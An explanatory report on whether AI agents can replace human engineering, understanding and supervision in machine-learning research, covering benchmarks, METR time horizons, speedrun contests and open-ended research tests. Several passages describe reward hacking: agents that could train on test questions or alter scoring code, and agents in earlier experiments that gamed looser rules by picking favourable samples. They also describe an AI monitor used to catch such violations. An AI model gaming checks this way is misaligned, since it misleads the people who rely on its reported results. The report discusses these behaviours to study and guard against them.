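# How far AI agents can replace human understanding and supervision of machine-learning work

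## What does machine-learning work consist of, and what would replacing the human mean?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. People in the field gather the examples, write the code that learns from them, run it on expensive chips, measure the results and decide what to change. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can carry out long tasks on a computer, have recently taken over much of this work, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. How much of the rest could they take over? And could people who had stopped doing the work still direct and check it? The answers depend on what the work is and on what "replacing" someone means, since people do more on a research project than type code.

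### Models, training runs and experiments

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units, with a number on each connection that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and even a small language model has billions of them. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. The model makes a prediction on an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats on an enormous number of examples. A training run is one execution of the whole process, from launch to finished weights.

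Developers train language models in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Pre-training exposes the model to a vast body of text and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it often fails to answer in the form a user asked for. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked answers. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the outputs that succeed. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour.

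A machine-learning experiment is usually a comparison between training runs. Researchers need many of them because intuition about models is unreliable. For example, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, reports that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. It attributes this to their narrow academic style. So researchers run ablations, in which they change one ingredient, hold everything else fixed and compare the results. If they changed two ingredients at once, they couldn't tell which one had improved the model. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations for a single model of 3 billion parameters. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

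To compare runs, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They also need to account for the random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In fine-tuning, the seed typically determines the order in which the model sees its examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Rerunning with only the seed changed shows how much a score varies by chance.

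### What turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software called a scaffold, which runs the model in a loop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can do post-training, describes this loop. The scaffold gives the model the task so far and searches the reply for any request to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. It carries out the request, adds the result to the text and gives everything to the model again. It also enforces permissions and condenses the record when a session becomes too long for the model to take in.

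The word "agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which uses a spectrum built from five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The glossaries of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give similar definitions, both with the condition that an agent works with little to no human oversight. That condition is awkward when the question is how much oversight agents need, so it is clearer to call an agent any AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, however closely a person watches it.

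### One small project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has a base model of 4 billion parameters, one high-end chip and ten hours. She wants a better score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. (The set-up is realistic. Rank and colleagues give agents almost exactly this job, with no starter code and no training data.)

She first has to decide what question to ask. The goal "raise the score" doesn't specify what she hopes to learn. If she wants to know whether worked solutions make better training material than bare answers, she needs at least two training runs that differ only in that respect.

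Next she needs training data. Public collections of maths problems are easy to find, but some contain errors and some contain the test questions or near copies of them. A model trained on those questions will score well without being any better at arithmetic, a problem known as data contamination. So she writes a filter to remove copies, and has to decide how close a match counts as one.

The code is fairly standard. It loads the model, feeds it the examples, adjusts the weights, and saves the result. Writing it still involves choices, such as how large each adjustment should be and how many times to go through the data. Before training, she scores the untouched model as a baseline.

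She launches the first run and watches the loss, a running measure of prediction error that should fall smoothly. If it spikes, she must decide whether to wait or stop the run. The run may also be too slow. Rank and colleagues reproduce a record of an agent working on a similar task, with a programming benchmark instead of the maths one. Its first training attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out at 38 per cent, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. Then the scoring program crashed because a configuration file was missing, and the agent fetched the file.

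A bug that lets a run finish with a wrong score is worse than one that crashes it, because a crash is easy to notice. For example, a scoring script that expects "1200" might mark "1,200" wrong. For benchmarks like GSM8K, Hugging Face advises reading a few of the model's answers by hand to confirm that the script extracts them correctly.

Suppose bare answers give 52 per cent and worked solutions give 55. A score $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is 1.4 percentage points. For the gap between two such scores, the standard error is about 1.9 points if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if she compares the models question by question. A three-point gap is therefore suggestive at best, and on a smaller test it would be useless as evidence. The AIME, a competition exam that researchers often use for this purpose, has 30 questions, so one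 extra correct answer moves the score by more than three points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, recommend averaging at least ten scoring runs on tests of that size, and warn that prompt wording, sampling settings and hardware can shift the result.

All of that concerns noise in the measuring. Training adds its own. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, recount how they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and spent several weeks treating this as a fault in their data. They built five more data sets. Only then did they retrain one configuration with a new seed and nothing else changed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. They also give the arithmetic for avoiding this. To have a 90 per cent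 chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5 per cent threshold, when scores scatter between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, one needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. With their estimate of $\sigma$, 4.4 points, a three-point gap calls for about 45 runs of each. That estimate rests on three runs of a much larger model, and the researcher's small one may well be steadier. Still, she has ten hours.

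A gap that persists when the experiment is repeated still needs interpreting. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often fail a test because they put the answer in the wrong format, which a little fine-tuning quickly fixes. The worked solutions may have taught the model some arithmetic, or only to finish with a number on its own line. She could find out by adding a few solved problems to the base model's prompt, to show it the expected format, and scoring it again.

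The researcher then has to decide what to try next: more seeds, cleaner data, reinforcement learning, or dropping the idea. She can't try everything, and even a flawless experiment wastes computing time if it tests a choice that doesn't matter. Finally, she writes up the work and decides how much to claim. She could report the same result as "worked solutions improve mathematical reasoning" or, more narrowly, as "on this model and this test, worked solutions scored three points higher in one run."

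Real projects are less orderly. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and analysis in which any surprise can start a smaller loop within it. Most stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, though these seem to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take much more. An agent could therefore do most of the work in a project, measured in hours, while humans still made the most important decisions.

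### Labour, understanding and supervision

The researcher could instead give the same project to an agent overnight, with a single instruction to raise the score. In the morning there would be a trained model, a score of 58 and a tidy summary. The agent would have done the labour of gathering the data, writing the code, keeping the runs going and fixing the crashes.

She doesn't yet know why the score went up. Understanding here means knowing why the steps work and when they will stop working. The practical test is whether she can predict if the gain will hold on longer problems, or with a scoring script that accepts bad formatting. The agent's summary may contain an explanation, and it may be right, but so far her only reason to believe it is that it reads well.

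She has also done little supervision, which means setting the goal, watching the work, checking the result and deciding whether to accept it, correct it or stop it. Some of what she might need to check is covered by PostTrainBench's rules, which forbid the agent to train on the test questions, alter the scoring code, or fine-tune any model other than the one provided. Each of these would raise the score without making the original model better at maths, so they can't be detected from the score alone. Doing well on a stated measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Rank and colleagues use a second AI model to look for violations, and they give any run it flags the score of the unmodified model.

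An agent can therefore do the labour without anyone providing the understanding or supervision. Likewise, a student can follow a recipe without knowing why it works, and the head of a laboratory supervises plenty of work she no longer does. But the three depend on one another. Two of Owen's interviewees doubted that researchers could hand over implementation and still know their problem well enough. One of them said that for work nobody has done before, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing the research. Four interviewees worried that if an AI system's output is unreliable, someone has to inspect it, and the inspection may take up the time saved.

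In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, which makes understanding part of supervision. They think automation could help oversight, because researchers relieved of routine coding have more time for checking and agents leave extensive logs. It could also weaken oversight, because people who stop working hands-on may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. The definition suits their purpose of finding things to measure, but it assumes that supervision needs understanding, which is a question that evidence should settle. Supervision may not always need it. The researcher could test the overnight model on problems the agent had no access to, and learn something reliable about it without understanding any of the code.

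Agents would fully replace human labour if they could take a project from a one-sentence goal to a finished model and write-up as well as a competent researcher, across the range of projects a laboratory runs and without anyone stepping in when something odd breaks. They would replace human understanding if their accounts of why a method works predicted its failures on untried cases at least as well as the best researchers' accounts do. The work could then go forward even if no person held the explanation. Supervision would be replaced if agents or other programs chose the intermediate goals, inspected the results and halted bad runs, and people acted on those verdicts without checking them. This is harder than it looks, because somebody needs a reason to trust the final checker. Supervision also includes choosing the overall aim, such as making a model better at maths, which is a matter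 of authority more than skill. An agent might choose the aim more wisely, but people would then no longer be directing the work.

### Verifiable tasks and research judgement

The steps of the project also differ in how their success can be checked. A program can quickly and reliably check whether the script ran, whether training finished inside ten hours, and whether the score on unseen questions is higher. Tasks like these are called verifiable. No program can determine whether the question was worth asking, whether to distrust a three-point gap, or whether to abandon the approach at hour six. These decisions require research judgement, which is skill in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when to give up. Open-ended research, in which the researcher must choose the method and often the measure of success along the way, involves many such decisions.

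Almost any estimate of what agents can replace would be unreliable if it mixed the two kinds of task. Benchmarks favour tasks with automatic scoring because they are easy to mark, so a high score is mostly evidence about verifiable work. Training also favours verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common part of post-training, uses tasks such as maths and coding where a program can confirm success, so agents may well improve fastest there. Verifiable work is also easier to supervise, because people can check a result with little effort even when they could not have produced it. A poor choice of research direction, by contrast, may take months to show, and nobody sees what the alternative would have yielded.

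How hard a task is and how easily its result can be verified are separate questions. A mathematical proof can take experts a century to find and still be something a computer can check line by line, while deciding whether to rerun an experiment with a new seed is easy but harder to verify. Whether a task is verifiable also depends on how its goal is stated. "Raise the GSM8K score" is verifiable. "Make the model better at maths" is only partly so, because the score is an imperfect measure of ability and becomes less accurate the harder someone optimises for it. "Find out why worked solutions help" is open-ended research, though it may use the same model, the same chip and much of the same code.

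## Can agents do routine machine-learning engineering?

Much of the engineering in a machine-learning project consists of verifiable tasks. In late 2024, agents did short tasks of this kind well but fell behind human experts on longer ones. Two years later, they usually match or beat the skilled people evaluators hire for comparison when the instructions are complete and the scoring is automatic. Real engineering often lacks complete instructions and automatic scoring, and much of the disagreement about the measurements is over how much that matters.

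### Experts and agents on the same tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, made one of the first direct comparisons of AI agents with human experts. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven machine-learning tasks, each with a scoring function and access to high-end chips. The tasks include making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the resulting model, speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip), and predicting the best settings for a large training run from small runs. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents worked on the same tasks.

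The experts found the tasks hard. They scored above zero in 82 per cent of attempts, but matched or beat METR's own strong solutions in only 24 per cent.

Whether experts or agents did better depended on how much time they had. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. At 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one agent wrote a faster kernel than any expert did. But the agents gained little from extra hours. The experts could build on what they had learned earlier about the code, whereas agents in 2024 tended to try variations on their first idea. The agents did best when they made many short attempts and kept the best one.

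### Competitions, replications and post-training

Three other benchmarks cover jobs closer to everyday engineering. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor for a given data set. The agent receives the data and the rules, and must prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. A program compares its score with the original human leaderboard to determine which medal, if any, it would have won. A bronze requires a finish in roughly the top 10 per cent in a large competition and the top 40 per cent in a small one. When Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *MLE-bench*, the best agent earned at least a bronze in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports 56.4 per cent for ML-Master 2.0, an agent whose scaffold stores lessons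 from earlier experiments and feeds them into later ones.

That is a large rise in a little over a year, but medals are an inconsistent measure because Kaggle entrants range from students to professionals. Many winners also publish their solutions, so the models' pre-training data probably includes material about some of these competitions.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can do a very common job, getting somebody else's code to work. It uses 90 published papers from computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, works out which commands to run, and answers questions about the results. The best agent at launch got 21 per cent of these right. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78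 per cent, which rose to 95 per cent once people corrected errors in the automatic marking.

The same model had scored only 42 per cent in the researchers' own scaffold. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold for programming, raised its score to 78 per cent. A benchmark result therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a low score can mean that nobody has yet connected the model to its tools properly. The marking errors also matter more as agents approach a perfect score, because faults in the test make up a growing share of the remaining "failures".

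PostTrainBench is the hardest of the three and the closest to the work of an AI company. Each agent has ten hours and one chip to improve a small base model, which was the researcher's job in the example project. Rank and colleagues ran it with four base models and seven target benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions. At launch, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1 per cent.

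Each side had advantages in this comparison. The developers had teams, far more computing power and no ten-hour limit, but each had to produce a general-purpose model, while the agent could train for a single test. Agents sometimes beat the developers this way. One built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Google model to 89 per cent on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. In early 2026, then, agents could already run post-training and could beat a professional team on a narrow target, but they could not design a training recipe that worked broadly in ten hours.

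### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on these benchmarks don't share a unit, so a rise from 21 to 95 per cent on one test can't be compared with a rise from 17 to 56 on another. Every test also stops being informative once agents' scores approach the maximum. METR's time horizon is an attempt to put all the results on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for the task.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. About four people typically attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. The geometric mean suits quantities that differ by ratios, because one very slow person doesn't dominate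 the result.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, with no human help. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs that passed by specification gaming. The calculation doesn't include how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may well finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

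The last step is to fit a curve. Let $t$ be the human time for a task and $p$ the agent's probability of success. METR's standard model, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number $\alpha$ reflects the agent's general ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Using the logarithm of $t$ means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Setting $p$ to one half makes the left side zero, so the 50 per cent horizon $h$ is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the curve becomes

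$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

This example uses a model with a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.6. A two-hour task is about 3.75 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 3.75, or 2.25, and the model should succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A 50-hour task is 0.89 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives log-odds of −0.53 and a success rate of about 37 per cent. The model's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon.

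The same curve crosses 80 per cent at about five and a half hours and 99 per cent at about eight minutes. The 99 per cent figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be treated as a measurement, since METR would need many more very short tasks to check it. But it shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of 50 per cent.

### The figures for November 2026

METR's first plot of time horizons, from March 2025, showed them doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing a little over threefold a year (METR 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers; in March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

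METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best agents. By May 2026 its chart carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had shown the problem two months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set were long enough for the model to fail, so the data hardly constrained the upper end. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by March already thought this much too conservative.

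With so few hard tasks left, statistical details also began to matter. In a March research note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older models.

### Uncertain human times

Every horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and those times are less reliable than the chart's precision suggests. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the set METR used until May 2026. For 29 per cent of them, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. The gaps are largest among the longest tasks, where they do the most harm. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

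In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Treating each human time as a rough estimate, rather than as an exact number as in the original method, widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts at which people failed raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because METR's average covers only those who finished, and those who gave up would have taken longer. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent throughout.

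The growth rate of time horizons can be reliable even if their absolute lengths aren't. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, which shifts the line on a logarithmic scale up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias of this kind that the public data can't rule out. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for an ordinary engineer, and horizons are growing faster than the published rate.

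Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. They estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI model depends on the time it takes a person, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. They find that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for a model than one that takes three minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part, because the relation is close to a straight line outside that range and current models can do tasks much longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

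### What half the time means

A 50 per cent success rate mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't, rather than an even chance of success on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

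This limits how far retrying can make up for unreliability. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, three attempts would give at least one success in seven cases out of eight. With GPT-5's pattern of results, however, no number of attempts would solve much more than two thirds of the tasks. Extra attempts also help only if a program or a person can identify a successful one. A program can do this with almost no effort on a verifiable task, but on other tasks a person has to read every attempt.

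An engineer who wants to leave an agent alone overnight needs better than even odds of success, so the 80 per cent horizon seems more useful than the 50 per cent one, but METR's data don't determine it precisely. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so the fit can't match the top and bottom of the success curve separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the published 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also finds that four differently shaped growth curves fit the past about equally well but predict very different futures, which is a problem more for forecasting than for measuring current agents.

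### Clean tasks and messy jobs

For real engineering, the most important objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, so that a newcomer and an agent both have a fair chance at them. An engineer's ordinary work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of existing code, and unwritten rules about what colleagues will accept. METR acknowledges this difference. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and a person who already knew the project might need much less time. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be something a colleague would send back.

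Training probably widens this gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are verifiable areas that AI companies have targeted in training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update tries to address the problem by including some open-ended tasks, and the models did much worse on them.

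Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the largest estimate of the gap between METR-style time horizons and those for companies' internal work. Naam compares a METR-style horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026, at 80 per cent success, with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to agents. The METR-style horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's. The companies' own horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

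The ratio is probably too big. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement but a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours at 50 per cent success, which corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80 per cent on the illustrative curve above. Naam also lists the objection that staff may give agents jobs that nobody could do as stated. Even if five and a half hours replaces 26.7, the internal figure is still shorter by a factor of more than 25, though this factor is only a rough guide because the calculation uses an invented slope. These problems are still unlikely to explain the whole gap, and its direction agrees with what METR has found about messy tasks.

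### Making training faster

Time horizons are measured using tasks that an agent either passes or fails. In optimisation tasks, the agent instead keeps improving a metric until its time runs out. AI companies have plenty of this work, because a training run that takes half as long costs about half as much.

Anthropic tests its new models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model on CPUs, without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

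The test shows a large improvement between models, because the program stayed the same while the speed-up grew about seventeenfold in eleven months. It doesn't show that the later model is thirteen times as good as an expert. The human figure is the time needed to reach a fairly low mark, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get with a free week. The program also starts out slow, with many easy gains available, whereas skilled people have already spent months working on a company's real training code.

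Public speed contests are harder to improve on because people have already heavily optimized the code. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants try to train a program to sort small photographs into ten categories with 94 per cent accuracy, as quickly as possible on one chip. The best human entry took about 2.6 seconds. In 2025 the start-up Hiverge cut the record to about 2 seconds, using a system in which language models propose changes to the code and a program keeps whichever version scores best. This approach suits such short experiments because the system can test thousands of bad ideas, so it needs little skill in choosing which ones to try.

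In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed level of prediction error in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of this contest where most of the gains come from the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's weights in response to its errors. Each agent had eight high-end chips, no internet access, and instructions to keep going and never ask for help. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry had needed 2,600.

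To guard against lucky results, Prime Intellect required an agent claiming a record to train its recipe eight times, using seeds it couldn't change. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Agents in earlier experiments had gamed looser rules by picking favourable samples.

Claude Fable 5 came closest to the human record, closing 82 per cent of the gap with 2,726 steps. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent and GPT-5.5 just 8 per cent. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three attempts, and Prime Intellect warns that results vary a lot between attempts.

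After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, which closed about 41 per cent of the gap. It took nearly nine days to close 82 per cent. Unlike the agents in RE-Bench, which gained little from longer sessions, Fable 5 doubled its lead over the baseline during a week of unsupervised work.

The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published methods, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. They differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the odds justified it. They also retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that had each made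 results worse alone, and found some that helped together.

Some of the agents' work showed the care that the Greek fine-tuning project lacked for several weeks. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting that estimate. In 42, it also discovered that repeating a run with the same seed gives slightly different results, because the chips' arithmetic isn't entirely deterministic. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller differences for the same money.

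Newer models are probably better still. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a low-budget version of the same speedrun, along with information from Anthropic.

### One agent post-trains another model

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, post-trained a smaller model named Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a prompt that OpenAI called "fairly under-specified". Sol had to find the right training configuration, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running properly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

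The first accounts made it sound as if Sol had devised the training itself. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an exchange in which Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, objected that Sol seemed to have received only a small task. Jason Liu of OpenAI then clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. The agent's job was to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu thought the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, and still considered it a huge deal.

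Sol had a great deal of direction beyond its short prompt. OpenAI had already decided to create Luna, and had decided what it was for and when to train it. The configuration files also reflected years of staff decisions about data, rewards and settings. Adapting a recipe to a smaller model is still substantial work. Settings that suit a large model can fail on a small one, and a mistake could waste a lot of expensive chip time.

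This episode required a different skill from PostTrainBench. The agents in PostTrainBench had to invent a recipe from scratch and fell well short of professional teams, while Sol started with a professional recipe and got it running on a new model. When Sol had to find improvements on its own in the speedrun, it closed about a third of the gap to the best human result.

### Which steps agents now do as well as skilled people

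Getting existing code to run is the routine task that agents can most clearly do. On CORE-Bench, agents went from failing at most of these jobs to succeeding at nearly all of them in about fifteen months, and the models have improved since. PostTrainBench and Sol provide evidence that agents can also write a standard training script, fix it when it crashes and launch it on the right chips.

The same goes for making code faster. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but those people were not specialists and had limited time. In Prime Intellect's test, the specialists who hold the nanoGPT record were still ahead of every agent.

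People and agents now mostly do this kind of work together, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, much like the task in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the result measures the difference between the two models and doesn't show how much the people contributed.

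Only the best agents run a series of noisy experiments well. Fable 5 handled seeds and repeats with more discipline than many people would, while other models tested in the same period discarded good ideas after a single run. A laboratory can't assume that an agent that writes good code also has this skill.

Agents remain weaker at designing a post-training recipe that works across many abilities, at least on results from early 2026. They are also weaker when a job depends on things that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to "fix the slow data loader" may know that another team relies on its odd behaviour, but the agent has no way to find out unless somebody left a note. Agents do this kind of job well when they have that note and a test that fails if the behaviour breaks, but a person who knows the system well has to write both.

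## Can agents carry out open-ended research?

Most engineering tasks come with a chosen problem and an automatic score, but open-ended research usually lacks at least one of them. Only a few teams have tested agents on complete projects of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents scored 97 per cent on a research problem where two human researchers had scored 23 per cent. That summer, expert graders rejected both of the papers that agents had written for another test. These results are compatible because people had already done much more of the research before Anthropic's agents started.

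### Peer review as a test

One test is to send reviewers a paper without telling them that an agent wrote it. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, chooses an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that one of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

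Sakana submitted three manuscripts to the workshop, which accepted 70 per cent of submissions. One met the standard for acceptance, whereas about two of three average submissions would have. So the system could write something that passes for a modest workshop paper, which was new in 2025, but the result is weak evidence about whether it can do good research.

Peer review is also inconsistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite experiments at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Since agents write papers cheaply, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

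### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised a different test, the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central research question of a good paper that isn't yet public, so the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because these graders have spent months on the same question, they are less likely than a busy stranger to be fooled by a plausible manuscript.

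The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question from one paper was whether people can measure and control a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, through targeted changes to its weights. Researchers already steer personas by altering a model's internal signals while it writes, but this method has known flaws.

The other paper concerned TabPFN, a type of neural network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, its accuracy can drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data merely look different, for example because a clinic has changed its units. The alarm also had to rely on a property specific to this type of network.

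Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had a computer with full internet access, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for chips, and five days to finish. The original researchers helped set these budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline to six days, and to ask for a more readable draft.

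The persona paper got a 2 (reject) on the conference's six-point scale, and the TabPFN paper got a 1 (strong reject). David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

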